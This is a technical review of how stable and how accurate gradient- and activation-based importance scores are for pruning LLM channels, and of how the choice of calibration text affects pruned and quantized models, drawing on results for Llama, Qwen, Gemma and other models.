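Indirect evidence suggests that LP scores were still imprecise at the default sample size. Cherilyn and Safaai used a variant of their pruning method to remove half of the feed-forward channels in Llama-3.1-8B. Perplexity on WikiText-2 was 79.3 when they calibrated with 32 sequences from the same corpus, 55.7 with 64 and 48.4 with 128. If the scores were already precise at 64 sequences, doubling the number should have changed perplexity little. However, the variant also estimates how far channels duplicate one another, so some of the improvement may come from better estimates of this duplication.

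### Repeated samples in other studies

*RACE* selected feed-forward channels using different numbers of MBPP+ coding problems, silenced the top 1% in each layer, and compared the loss of accuracy on code with the loss on other tasks. The results fluctuated with small and medium samples, and the damage was most specific to code with all 378 problems. Sample size therefore matters even for RACE's score, which uses no loss gradient and subtracts a margin for uncertainty, but the test doesn't show how many of the selected channels changed.

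The closest study of noise in a gradient-based method is about circuits, not channels. A circuit is a small network of connected components that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour, such as choosing the right verb form. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested EAP-IG, which scores each connection by estimating how much the output would change if the connection carried its value from an altered prompt. The estimate is the difference between the connection's values on the original and altered prompts, multiplied by an averaged gradient. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three simple language tasks.

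To measure sampling noise, they used the bootstrap, which creates new datasets by drawing examples at random from the original with replacement, so some examples appear several times and others not at all. They repeated this 100 times and compared the resulting circuits.

| Change to the data | Mean Jaccard similarity between circuits |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 |
| New datasets from the same broad distribution | 0.790 |
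| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 |

Méloux and colleagues conclude that individual connections fluctuate with the sample, while the general mechanism is somewhat more robust to changes in the prompts. It is odd that the bootstrap changes the circuits more than new datasets do, because new datasets of the same size also contain different examples and should produce about as much sampling noise. Another difference between the tests, such as the size of the datasets, probably explains the gap. The circuits are also small, so replacing a single connection can lower the similarity considerably. In one Llama model, most circuits had fewer than 30 connections and some had only six.

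Méloux and colleagues also separated two sources of variation that a resampling test combines. In GPT-2 small, they calculated the exact effect of each connection for each input. The standard deviation across inputs was often about half the average effect. With a simpler gradient approximation, called EAP, it was often larger than the average. So a component's importance varies from one input to the next, even within a single task, and the approximation adds more variation.

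Averaging reduces both kinds of variation. If the standard deviation equals the average, 100 independent inputs reduce the relative error of the mean to 10%. For LP with a κ of 10,000, the standard deviation of q² is about 100 times its average, so reaching 10% takes many more observations.

Gradient-based rankings can be almost unrelated to each other when there is almost no averaging. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) used gradient attribution to rank neurons in separate recordings of a model stuck repeating itself. For recordings from the same prompt, the average rank correlation was 0.056 in one model and 0.122 in another, and the overlap between the top 100 neurons was 0.097 and 0.205. Each ranking came from a single recording, so this is a much harder test than comparing two calibration sets. The paper used the rankings only to suggest candidate neurons, and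 relied on other tests to decide which ones to edit.

### The missing control

The most direct way to separate noise from domain effects is to compare the top sets from two samples of the same domain that share no documents and are the same size as the samples used across domains. The overlap between these sets is the within-domain reliability, which is the highest overlap one could reasonably expect between different domains. Neither Cherilyn and Safaai nor Eswar and colleagues report this comparison.

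Suppose two separate samples of encyclopedia prose gave supernode sets with a Jaccard similarity of 0.60, and so did two samples of code. A similarity of 0.06 between prose and code would then mostly reflect a real domain effect. If the within-domain similarity were only 0.08, nearly all of the apparent dependence on domain would be noise. The activation-based score needs the same within-domain comparison, because its greater stability across domains may come partly from lower noise.

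If the within-domain figure fell in between, researchers could correct the correlation between the logarithms of the scores for noise. The standard correction divides the correlation between domains by the geometric mean of the two within-domain correlations. For example, if log scores correlate at 0.6 between prose and code and at 0.8 within each, the corrected correlation is 0.75. The correction assumes that the errors in the two samples are unrelated, which is another reason to keep documents from appearing in both.

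Increasing the sample size would provide a second check. If noise were the only cause, the overlap between domains would keep rising towards 1 as the samples grew, whereas a real domain effect would make it level off below the within-domain figure. The basic control, with two samples from each of the four domains, would take about two hours on one A100, at about 15 minutes per LP calculation on Llama-3.1-8B.

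## Is the more reproducible score the more accurate one?

A score is accurate if the model depends heavily on the channels with high scores and little on those with low ones. Reproducibility can't show this, because even a random list of channels saved to a file is perfectly reproducible when the calibration text changes. Researchers check accuracy by deleting channels and measuring the damage. In the audit by Eswar and colleagues, the two scores with the most stable selections were also the least accurate. Activation-based scores do better in other tests.

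### The removal test

Eswar and colleagues adapted their test from a method for checking explanations of classifiers, in which researchers delete parts of the input and see how the output changes. For a language model it runs like this:

1. Rank all rows of the attention and feed-forward matrices by one score. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,376,256 of them.
2. Set the lowest-ranked rows to zero, for example the bottom 30%, and measure perplexity. If the score is accurate, perplexity rises little.
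3. Restore the model, set the same number of top-ranked rows to zero, and measure again. If the score is accurate, perplexity rises a lot.

The model gets no retraining after a deletion, so nothing repairs a poor choice.

The effect of deleting a single unit is usually too small to measure. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, removed feed-forward channels from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. The median effect of removing one channel was about a quarter of the numerical error. Single-channel effects measured on two halves of the calibration text had a rank correlation of 0.06, compared with 0.78 for groups of 100 channels. In 90% of the groups, the sum of the single-channel effects had the opposite sign to the effect of removing the whole group. Removal tests therefore delete many units at once, and their results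 include interactions that a score for single units can't capture.

### Stable rankings that destroy the model

This table gives the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B on WikiText-2 after each deletion. The intact model's perplexity is 10.6, higher than Cherilyn and Safaai's 6.2, probably because the test passages here are shorter and give the model less context.

| Score | Lowest 5% deleted | Lowest 30% deleted | Highest 5% deleted | Highest 30% deleted |
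|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 13 | 98 | 653,000 | 1,400,000 |
| LRP | 71 | 830 | 611,000 | 8,320,000 |
| Mean activation | 4,175 | 140,000 | 715,000 | 931,000 |
| Wanda | 77,800 | 360,000 | 38,100 | 976,000 |
| Weight size | 91,800 | 1,050,000 | 21,800 | 2,030,000 |
| Random | 5,647 | 762,000 | 101 | 645,000 |

A model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000. Deleting the 30% of rows that mean activation ranks lowest makes the model slightly worse than that. Deleting the 30% that integrated gradients ranks lowest damages the model badly, but it can still predict text.

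Wanda and mean activation changed least when the calibration sample shrank. Integrated gradients was less stable, but this did little to reduce its accuracy. The channels it selected from only 8 samples gave a perplexity of 123, about a thousandth of the perplexity that mean activation gave with all 128 samples.

Instability isn't a sign of accuracy either. LRP was the least stable of the four scores, but integrated gradients was more accurate in this model. Four scores are too few to establish a general relationship between stability and accuracy.

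The results for the highest-ranked rows separate the scores less well. By 30%, every selection, including the random one, has destroyed the model, and differences between perplexities in the millions mean little. Eswar and colleagues summarise each test with the validity gap, which is the perplexity for the highest-ranked rows minus that for the lowest-ranked rows. The perplexity for the highest-ranked rows dominates this gap. In Qwen3-8B, mean activation has a gap of 311 million, compared with 37 million for LRP and 27 million for integrated gradients, although it is far worse at finding rows the model can lose.

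At 5%, the results for the highest-ranked rows are more informative. Deleting mean activation's top rows does about as much damage as deleting those of the gradient-based scores, and far more than deleting random rows. The top 5% contains nearly 69,000 rows, so a few vital ones could account for all the damage, but mean activation clearly puts some vital rows near the top. It fails at 30% because it also puts important rows near the bottom.

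### The same test on other models and another corpus

Eswar and colleagues repeated the test on four more models. The table gives the perplexity after deleting the lowest-ranked 30% of rows.

| Model | Intact | Integrated gradients | LRP | Mean activation | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.5 | 603 | 288 | 93,800 | 359,000 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.3 | 993 | 599 | 89,800 | 347,000 |
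| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 98 | 830 | 140,000 | 360,000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | 229 | 724 | 65,900 | 19,500,000 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 19.0 | 135 | 514 | 188,000,000 | 907,000 |

The gap between the two kinds of score appears in every model. The methods also have the same order of stability in Qwen3-8B as in Llama-3.1-8B, from Wanda (most stable) to LRP (least stable). In Qwen3-8B, deleting the rows Wanda ranked as "unimportant" gave a higher perplexity than deleting the "important" ones (19.5 million against 9.7 million). Random deletion produced a similar reversal in that model, so the result is better evidence that Wanda's ranking carried little information than that it was reversed.

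The result reverses for Gemma-3-12B at smaller deletions. Removing the 10% of rows ranked lowest by Wanda or mean activation left its perplexity at 19.0, compared with 36 for LRP and 57 for integrated gradients. Its average accuracy on eight benchmark tasks stayed at 69.2%, the same as the intact model's. The gradient-based scores missed many of these rows, which apparently do nothing on ordinary text. If the rows hardly activate, they are the easiest ones for an activation-based score to find. At 15%, the activation-based scores did far worse, with perplexities of 680 for mean activation and 15,100 for Wanda, against about 70 for both gradient-based scores.

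Low perplexity can also overstate how well a damaged model works. After the 30% deletion in Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy on the eight tasks fell from 67% to 38% with integrated gradients, 32% with random deletion, 30% with mean activation and 29% with LRP. Deletion by LRP left the model no more accurate than random deletion did, even though it gave a perplexity about 900 times lower.

The gradient-based selections also worked on text from another corpus. Selections made with C4 web text and tested on WikiText-2 gave perplexities of 732 for LRP and 206 for integrated gradients, although many of the selected rows differed from those chosen with WikiText-2. LRP did slightly better than it had with WikiText-2 selections, while integrated gradients did about half as well. Many rows near the cut-off are probably about equally dispensable, so a selection can change a lot without becoming much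 worse. Mean activation remained useless, with a perplexity of 264,000.

### Choosing layers and choosing rows

Much of the gradient-based advantage comes from how the deleted rows are distributed across layers. Eswar and colleagues built controls that took the same number of rows from each layer as LRP or integrated gradients, but chose the rows within each layer at random. They intended these controls as a check on a method that averages the two rankings, but the controls also show what each score adds by itself.

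| Rows deleted (30%) | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random rows from the whole model | 762,000 | 7,190,000 |
| Random rows, with LRP's number per layer | 459 | 649 |
| LRP's own rows | 830 | 724 |
| Random rows, with integrated gradients' number per layer | 1,301 | 3,239 |
| Integrated gradients' own rows | 98 | 229 |

In both models, cutting the rows LRP chose gave worse results than cutting random rows from the same layers. LRP's success at finding dispensable rows therefore comes from choosing the right layers, and its choice of rows within them adds nothing. Integrated gradients did choose rows well. Cutting the rows it selected gave perplexities 13 to 14 times lower than cutting the random ones.

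The audit has no such control for mean activation or Wanda. Both may fail largely because they compare raw sizes between layers and between different kinds of matrix, where a larger typical value need not mean greater importance. The correlations fit this explanation. When all rows of Llama-3.1-8B are ranked in a single list, integrated gradients and mean activation have a rank correlation of −0.44. Cherilyn and Safaai found a rank correlation of 0.32 between LP and activation power within feed-forward layers. The two results also involve different scores and units, so the comparison is only suggestive.

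The audit is therefore strong evidence against ranking rows across a whole model by mean activation or by this form of Wanda. It is much weaker evidence about ranking channels within a layer, which is how researchers identify supernodes.

Song and colleagues provide a test that depends less on the choice of layers. Their method switches off low-scoring neurons separately for each input, with a threshold in each layer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Phi-2 did better when they ranked neurons by gradient-based scores than by output size. The difference was largest when few neurons stayed active. Integrated gradients and the signed product did best, and the absolute and squared products fell between these and output size. LP also squares the product, but it averages over a whole calibration sample, where signed values would cancel.

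### Does deletion measure importance?

Deletion can push a model into internal states that never arose in training. The damage might then come from the unfamiliar input to later layers, and the deleted row might have contributed little of value. Researchers who evaluate explanations of classifiers have met this problem by retraining the model after each deletion, in a protocol called ROAR (remove and retrain). Eswar and colleagues don't retrain, but give four reasons why the objection doesn't explain their results:

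- Both halves of the test delete the same number of rows, so any general shock should cancel when one perplexity is subtracted from the other.
- Random deletion produces no large gap in favour of the supposedly important rows.
- In a separate experiment, they deleted rows to make Llama-3.1-8B refuse harmful requests. LRP's rows raised refusal of hateful requests from 49% to 81%, while random rows from the same layers lowered it to 27% on average.
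- The edited models for hate and crime still answered most harmless requests in that test and kept their fluency, so they weren't simply broken.

The first reply is weak because subtraction cancels a shock only if the shock adds the same amount to both perplexities, and the perplexities of destroyed models vary by millions. The replies about refusal are stronger, but they concern a different task and the top rows of a different ranking.

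The model still had a perplexity of 98 after losing the 30% of its rows that integrated gradients ranks lowest. Deleting that many rows doesn't destroy a model by itself, so the outcome must depend on which rows are deleted. Deleting some rows could still do damage mainly by changing the scale of later inputs, and the test can't separate that from the loss of useful information.

A component can also be removed by setting it to its average activation instead of zero, which keeps the inputs to later components closer to their normal range. Mishra used this method to score attention heads. When Cherilyn and Safaai set supernodes to their averages, the model's performance still dropped sharply, so unfamiliar zeros can explain only part of the harm from removing supernodes.

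### Removing supernodes

Cherilyn and Safaai tested whole feed-forward channels instead of single rows. They removed half the channels in Llama-3.1-8B without retraining, taking at most 70% from any layer. Perplexity was 55.8 when they protected the supernodes and above 800,000 when supernodes were among the first channels removed. Protecting random channels instead gave a perplexity of 55.9, because the LP ranking already kept the supernodes far from the cut-off for removal.

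They also removed random sets of channels, all the same size but chosen to include different shares of the supernodes. Perplexity rose with that share, so the number of channels removed can't explain the rise. When they removed channels one at a time, those with high LP also did more damage on average, and LP found the most damaging channels more often than activation power did.

These tests show that the model depends on channels that LP ranks highly. To compare LP with other scores, Cherilyn and Safaai used each score to choose which half of the channels to remove. The table includes seven published pruning methods in versions that remove whole channels.

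| Method | Supernodes removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| LP, supernodes protected | 0% | 55.8 |
| Activation power | 19.6% | 65.5 |
| RIA | 15.5% | 109.7 |
| SlimLLM | 22.0% | 178.2 |
| OWL | 22.0% | 585.4 |
| LLM-Pruner | 26.8% | 607.3 |
| Wanda | 24.3% | 989.2 |
| SparseGPT | 34.6% | 5,256 |
| Weight size | 41.7% | 9,790 |
| FLAP | 59.4% | 220,167 |

Apart from the LP method, ranking the methods by the share of supernodes they removed gives almost the same order as ranking them by perplexity, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The two exceptions are RIA, which removed fewer supernodes than activation power but did worse, and Wanda, which removed fewer than LLM-Pruner but did worse. However, the share predicts the amount of damage poorly. For example, SlimLLM and OWL removed nearly the same number of supernodes but ended with perplexities of 178 and 585.

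Activation power removed 897 of the 4,576 supernodes, yet its perplexity was only about ten points higher than LP's. Losing a fifth of the supernodes evidently can be almost harmless, depending on which ones are lost. Perhaps the most important supernodes also have large activations, so activation power keeps them and mainly removes those near the 1% cut-off. The share of supernodes removed would miss this because it counts them all equally. It also isn't a neutral measure, since LP defines the supernodes.

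### How far activation power and Wanda hold up

In Llama-3.1-8B, LP and activation power nearly tie on task accuracy as well as perplexity. Averaged over eight benchmark tasks, accuracy was 43.3% with LP and 42.6% with activation power, compared with 32.1% for Wanda and 72.1% for the intact model. The ten-point difference in perplexity between LP and activation power is smaller than the increase of about 24 points when a variant of the LP method used 32 calibration sequences instead of 64.

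Gradient-based scores can also give poor results. LLM-Pruner scores weights using loss gradients, but its perplexity was 607, about nine times that of activation power.

Activation power did much worse in Llama-3.1-70B, whose intact perplexity is 2.79.

| Feed-forward channels removed | LP | Wanda | Activation power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.23 | 8.96 | 8.81 |
| 50% | 10.71 | 15.43 | 26.84 |
| 70% | 36.29 | 349 | 421 |

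LP had the lowest perplexity at every level. Wanda was 15 times worse than activation power in the smaller model at 50%, but clearly better here. Which of the two activation-based scores does better therefore depends on the model, and a test on Llama-3.1-8B alone would have been misleading about both.

By contrast, LP and Wanda performed similarly on OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, when Cherilyn and Safaai removed between 20% and 70% of its feed-forward channels. At 50% removal, perplexity rose from 6.03 to 15.43 with LP and 15.20 with Wanda. LP had a small advantage only at the end of the range. Importance is highly concentrated in OLMo-2-7B, where the top 1% of channels hold a median of 71.7% of a layer's LP, compared with 58.7% in Llama-3.1-8B. Extreme concentration therefore doesn't by itself make an activation-based score fail.

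In three other models, Wanda did worse than a variant of the LP method that also considers how much channels duplicate one another. At 50%, Wanda's perplexity was 352 against the variant's 25 in Mistral-7B, 89 against 21 in Qwen2-7B and 62 against 20 in Llama-2-7B. LP did better overall, but its advantage ranged from nothing to a factor of nearly 18.

Wanda's poor results also come from using it for something it wasn't designed to do. Both research groups summed scores meant for comparing weights within a row to rank whole rows or channels. Cherilyn and Safaai report that removing half of the feed-forward weights in Llama-3.1-8B with the original form of Wanda gave a perplexity of only 9.3. Removing scattered weights is easier than removing whole channels, so the 9.3 isn't directly comparable to the 989. But a score that works well within rows may be useless for choosing which rows to keep.

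### When a stable selection is right

Stability and accuracy can also differ within a single ranking. Mishra scored each of the 336 attention heads in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B by how much replacing the head's output with its average raised the loss on the final answer to mathematics problems. The same head came first in all five calibration samples, with a score 113 times that of the runner-up. It also came first when the loss covered the reasoning before the answer, so ranking it first seems sound.

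Below the top head, the ranking was close to arbitrary, which a researcher who checked only whether the top head recurred would have missed. The model usually states the answer in its reasoning, so the final answer is easy to predict and its loss carries almost no information about the other heads. When Mishra used the ranking from the final answer to remove 40 heads, accuracy on school mathematics problems was 27.6 percentage points lower than with the ranking from the reasoning.

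Some researchers still choose activation-based scores for their consistency. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) multiplies activation size by the length of the channel's output weight vector. It uses this score instead of gradients because gradients may be noisy and depend on a particular loss or target response, which makes neurons harder to compare across languages and datasets. The paper supports its selection with the right kind of evidence, by silencing the neurons and checking the effect on safety.

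A gradient-free method can consistently select neurons that are important to the model. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) disturbs the input many times and scores each neuron by how much its activation changes. With enough disturbances and a text longer than ten tokens, repeated experiments identified exactly the same critical neurons. Silencing this small set severely damaged the model's language ability, which shows that the selected neurons were important. Repeatability alone would not have shown this.

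Combining activations with gradients also did better in a comparison that didn't involve removal. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) looks for groups of related neurons and compares how much the first 10,000 groups cover. Selecting neurons by activation times gradient gave 9.9% coverage, while three scores based on activation alone gave between 2.5 and 2.7%. Finding related neurons is a different goal from finding indispensable ones, so this result can't settle which score is more accurate for pruning. To find that out, a researcher has to run the removal test on the model in question, however stable the ranking is.

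## Does a different calibration text produce a different compressed model?

Most supernodes change when the calibration text changes from encyclopedia prose to code, but the pruned model may change little. A method that removes half of each layer's channels will still keep a supernode that drops from the top 1% to the top 20%. The effect on the compressed model depends on how many channels cross the cut-off and how much those channels matter to its performance.

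### Swapping the protected channels

Cherilyn and Safaai kept the text fixed and directly tested whether the choice of protected channels matters. Their pruning method protects 1% of the channels in each layer and removes the others in order of LP, lowest first. In Llama-3.1-70B, they protected either the top 1% by LP or the top 1% by activation size, and ranked the rest by LP both times. The two protected sets share 15.4% of their channels, or about 44 of the 287 in each layer. With half of all feed-forward channels removed, perplexity was 10.71 with either set. The two choices also gave similar results in four smaller models, at every level of removal from 10% to 70%.

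Cherilyn and Safaai's procedure almost guarantees their conclusion that activation outliers are an effective substitute for supernodes as the protected set. By default it removes at most 70% of the channels in any layer, lowest LP first, so the supernodes, which are in the top 30% by LP, survive whether or not they are protected. Protecting other channels changes little, because it spares at most 1% of channels and the method removes the same number from just above the cut-off instead. This is also why protecting random channels worked as well as protecting the supernodes in Llama-3.1-8B.

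The swap therefore doesn't show that the two sets matter equally, and the model collapses if supernodes are deliberately removed. The swap also doesn't show what a new calibration text would do, because new text changes the ranking of all the channels as well as which 1% are protected.

### Matching the calibration text to the test text

In their test of sample size, which removed half the feed-forward channels of Llama-3.1-8B, Cherilyn and Safaai also varied the source of the text.

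| Calibration text | Sequences | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 64 | 55.7 |
| WikiText-2 | 128 | 48.4 |
| C4 | 128 | 40.3 |
| WikiText-2 and C4 mixed | 128 | 49.9 |

With 128 sequences, calibrating on web pages gave better pruning results on encyclopedia text than calibrating on encyclopedia text did. This doesn't fit well with the paper's advice to calibrate on text similar to what the model will process in use. C4 is more varied, so it might give better estimates from the same number of tokens. But then the mixture should have landed somewhere between the two sources, and it did slightly worse than both. Some of the gap of 8.1 between C4 and WikiText-2 may be due to chance, since each figure is a single value with no spread and the gap is about the same as the gain from doubling the WikiText-2 sample from 64 to 128 sequences. The table also doesn't test the advice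 on text as different from prose as code, where it should matter most.

Matching did help in another experiment. In *GPrune-LLM*, Liu, Saxena and colleagues (2026) pruned Llama-2-7B to half its size with FLAP, an activation-based method that scores channels by how much their activations fluctuate. They calibrated FLAP on either WikiText-2 or the Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles.

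| Calibration text | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Perplexity on Penn Treebank | Average accuracy on seven commonsense tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 42.8 | 152.5 | 41.5% |
| Penn Treebank | 63.9 | 119.6 | 40.6% |
| None (intact model) | 12.2 | 48.4 | 62.9% |

Each compressed model had the lower perplexity on the kind of text used to calibrate it, but the models' average accuracy differed by only about one point. Judging by accuracy alone, the choice of calibration text would seem to hardly matter.

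Liu and colleagues also compared the change between texts with sampling noise. Feed-forward channels had a median rank correlation of 0.98 between samples of the same text, and 0.62 between WikiText-2 and the Penn Treebank. Nearly all of the change in this activation-based ranking therefore comes from the text. We can't assume the same of LP, which may be noisier, or of the top 1% of channels, which barely affect a correlation over all channels.

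### An average can hide a lost skill

Williams and Aletras compared several calibration sources and found mostly modest differences in accuracy averaged over general tests. Xu and colleagues found a similarly small effect on average general accuracy but a very large one on coding. They removed 60% of the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with SparseGPT, which deletes individual weights and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate. Every calibration set had the usual 128 sequences, and the results are averages over eight random seeds. The table gives the pruned model's score as a percentage of the intact model's. GSM8K and MetaMath are collections of mathematics problems, and the even mixture draws equal numbers of sequences from general, commonsense, code and mathematics text.

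| Calibration text | General | Commonsense | Code | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 60.7 | 84.4 | 0.4 | 14.5 | 40.0 |
| GSM8K | 50.8 | 84.6 | 11.1 | 49.1 | 48.9 |
| MetaMath | 46.2 | 81.8 | 19.9 | 52.2 | 50.0 |
| Even mixture | 59.7 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 | 58.8 |

The four models were within 2.85 percentage points of one another in accuracy on the commonsense tests, but they differed by up to 51.9 points in retained coding ability. The model calibrated on C4 had lost practically all of its ability to write programs.

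The 51.9-point difference is between C4 and a mixture that contains code. Among the three single sources in the table, the largest difference in coding was 19.5 points. Xu and colleagues repeated the evaluation on tests that had played no part in building the calibration sets. Average retention on those tests was 64.4% with the mixture and 44.4% with C4, so the mixture's advantage doesn't depend on calibrating with training examples from the same benchmarks.

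SparseGPT uses the calibration text both to choose which weights to remove and to adjust the rest, so these results don't isolate the effect of the choice. Wanda is a cleaner test because it leaves the remaining weights unchanged. With Wanda, the model calibrated on C4 kept 1.3% of its coding ability, and the one calibrated on the mixture kept 14.7%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 8.7% and 46.1%, a gap of 37 points that comes entirely from which weights Wanda removed. A different selection of weights can therefore produce a very different model, even when the score is activation-based. This result concerns individual weights, and no comparable test exists for supernodes chosen on code.

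Averaging over more skills can still hide the effect of the calibration text. When Llama-3.1-8B was pruned with Wanda, calibrating on C4, Wikipedia, GSM8K or MetaMath gave averages over all four skills within one point of each other. The models differed by about 7 points on general tests, 7 on code and 6 on mathematics, but these differences nearly cancelled out in the average.

### Light and heavy pruning

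The calibration text matters more as pruning removes more of the model. Xu and colleagues compared C4 with the even mixture at four pruning levels, again using SparseGPT on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Weights removed | Average retention with C4 | With the even mixture | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 93.3% | 97.9% | 4.6 |
| 40% | 81.7% | 91.3% | 9.6 |
| 50% | 62.1% | 79.3% | 17.2 |
| 60% | 40.0% | 58.8% | 18.8 |

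A method that removes 30% of the weights can mostly delete ones that don't matter for any text. Removing more means deleting weights that matter for some skills but not others, and the calibration text then determines which skills get worse.

Monaco and colleagues found that the calibration text had very little effect at 25% sparsity. They pruned the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B with Wanda, using samples from five categories of text, including mathematics, commonsense questions and general prose. Average accuracy on eleven tests was between 62.7% and 63.1% for all five, compared with 63.4% for the intact model. Matching the text to the task didn't reliably help. On a test of school mathematics, the model scored 76.3% after calibration on mathematics and 76.9% after calibration on general text. Pruning did so little damage that there was hardly any room for the choice of text to matter.

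None of these studies trained the pruned models further, and doing so might reduce the differences. When Kim and colleagues selected experts on different domains, final accuracy changed by less than two points, possibly because of the training that followed.

### Low-bit quantization

Quantization keeps every channel, so the calibration text affects how the method rounds the weights rather than which ones it keeps. The pattern is still similar. In *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization*, Jiang, Chen and Tian (2026) found the kinds of task on which two-bit models had lost the most accuracy. They then added training documents from those tasks to general text from the Pile and compared this mixture with the Pile alone in six models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, with four random seeds each.

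For SignRound V2, which repeatedly adjusts its rounding to fit the calibration text, the added documents raised average accuracy on ten tests by 1.83 points at two bits, 0.36 at three and 0.01 at four. At three bits, they barely changed accuracy for GPTQ and AWQ, which don't adjust their rounding repeatedly. At two bits, these two methods ruined the smaller models even without the added documents. On the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, however, the documents raised GPTQ's accuracy by 2.33 points at two bits.

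The gain for SignRound V2 was concentrated on the tasks that had supplied the extra text. In five of the models, accuracy rose by 3.86 points on three tests from the targeted families and by 0.20 points on five tests unrelated to the added documents. About 90% of the average gain remained when the calibration text marked wrong answers as correct, so the model wasn't simply picking up the answers. But Jiang and colleagues found that some test questions matched items in the calibration files, and they did not measure how much this affected accuracy.

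Other experiments found larger effects at four bits, on more specialised skills. He, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation*, compressed the chat version of Llama-3-8B, calibrating with either WikiText or questions about the skill they later tested.

| Compression method | Mathematics score: WikiText | Mathematics questions | Coding score: WikiText | Code questions |
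|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseGPT, half the weights removed | 19.2 | 23.6 | 15.3 | 19.3 |
| Wanda, four of every eight weights removed | 18.4 | 22.9 | 14.7 | 18.5 |
| GPTQ, four bits | 31.2 | 36.9 | 34.8 | 39.3 |
| AWQ, four bits | 36.5 | 41.9 | 38.7 | 44.6 |

Matching raised the score by 4 to 6 points in every case. The question format can't be the whole explanation, since calibrating on commonsense questions lowered the mathematics scores. The ten tests that Jiang and colleagues used cover knowledge, language and everyday reasoning, but include no code generation and no separate mathematics test. That could be why they saw no benefit at four bits.

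Calibrating on one subject can make the compressed model worse at other tasks. When He and colleagues calibrated SparseGPT on mathematics questions, the coding score fell from 15.3 to 14.2, commonsense accuracy fell from 41.9% to 39.6%, and perplexity rose from 20.2 to 23.9. Specialising this way is worthwhile if the model will only do mathematics, but it is a poor choice for a general assistant.

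### Mixing calibration texts

One remedy is to calibrate on several kinds of text at once. When SparseGPT removed 60% of the weights, an even mixture beat MetaMath, the best of the 15 single sources that Xu and colleagues tried, by 8.8 points in average retention. In Llama-3.1-70B, it was 5.8 points ahead of the strongest single source reported. However, MetaMath preserved more mathematics, and a mixture with extra code preserved 59.8% of coding ability, compared with 52.3% for the even mixture.

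Developers who lack suitable text collections can generate calibration text with the intact model. Xu and colleagues prompted the model for each of the four kinds of text, then kept samples that repeated few phrases and were neither too easy nor too hard for it to predict. With these samples, average retention was 57.1% in Llama-3.1-8B, slightly below the even mixture, and 75.8% in Qwen2.5-7B, slightly above the mixture's 74.0%.

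The benefit is much less clear for light pruning. Monaco and colleagues combined samples from several domains and reported an average accuracy of 64.5% for Llama-3.1-8B at 25% removal, compared with 63.1% for their best single domain. Almost all of this difference comes from one knowledge test, on which the pruned model scored 76.4% and the intact model 62.3%. Pruning is unlikely to have improved the model's knowledge by 14 points. If the pruned model had scored 62.5% on that test, the average for the single-domain models, its overall average would have been 63.2%, about the same as the best single domain.

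Choosing individual samples more carefully improves the compressed model slightly. He et al. grouped candidate samples by the activations they produced and took the most typical sample from each group, so that the set covered many activation patterns. With SparseGPT on Llama-3-8B, this gave a commonsense accuracy of 44.2%, compared with 42.7% for random samples of C4. The coding score rose only from 15.9 to 16.1, a much smaller gain than from calibrating on code questions.

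### Grouping channels by function

Another approach changes how the method compares channels. A single ranking favours channels that serve whatever is common in the calibration text, so a channel needed for a rarer kind of context can fall below the cut-off. Yu, An and colleagues, in *Improving Generalization in LLM Structured Pruning via Function-Aware Neuron Grouping*, try to prevent this by making channels compete only with others that do similar work:

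1. In each layer, they sort the calibration tokens into seven clusters according to the vectors that enter the feed-forward layer.
2. They score every channel on every cluster, using the average absolute value of activation times gradient.
3. They assign the channels to seven equal groups, one per cluster. An eighth group holds channels that rank high for many clusters, and the method never prunes it.
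4. They prune each of the seven groups separately, giving more weight to tokens similar to those that the group handles.

The method also removes less from blocks that change their input the most. With 40% of Llama-2-7B removed, it raised average accuracy on seven tests from 52.5% to 55.0%. Most of this gain, 1.4 points, came from varying the amount removed from each block. Keeping the shared group added 0.5 points, and pruning the groups separately added 0.6. Assigning channels to the groups at random gave only 53.9%, so the groups reflect real differences between channels.

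Changing the calibration text improved accuracy slightly more than grouping did. At 30% removal, with the amount removed from each block already adjusted, accuracy was 59.2% after calibration on WikiText-2. Grouping raised it to 59.8%, while switching to Alpaca, a set of instructions with responses, raised it to 60.4% without grouping. But the model calibrated on Alpaca had a perplexity of 10.2 on WikiText-2, compared with 7.2 for the grouped one. Yu and colleagues' grouping therefore gave about half the accuracy gain of better-matched text without the accompanying increase in perplexity.

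### Combining scores from several texts

If different texts give different rankings, one possible solution is to average them. Liu and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B reduced to half its size, starting from the token-weighted scores of Yu and colleagues.

| How the scores use the texts | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Perplexity on Penn Treebank | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 only | 36.3 | 154.2 | 45.7% |
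| Average of the scores on both texts | 43.0 | 115.9 | 42.2% |
| Average of the ranks on both texts | 50.3 | 144.7 | 42.8% |
| Both texts pooled into one sample | 42.9 | 114.2 | 42.0% |
| *GPrune-LLM*, using both texts | 36.8 | 129.8 | 47.2% |

Simple averaging and pooling improved the model on newspaper text but lowered commonsense accuracy by about three points. The even mixture succeeded, but it added code and mathematics, which the tests measured, whereas the researchers here added financial news and tested commonsense. Adding sources helps only if they cover skills that the others miss.

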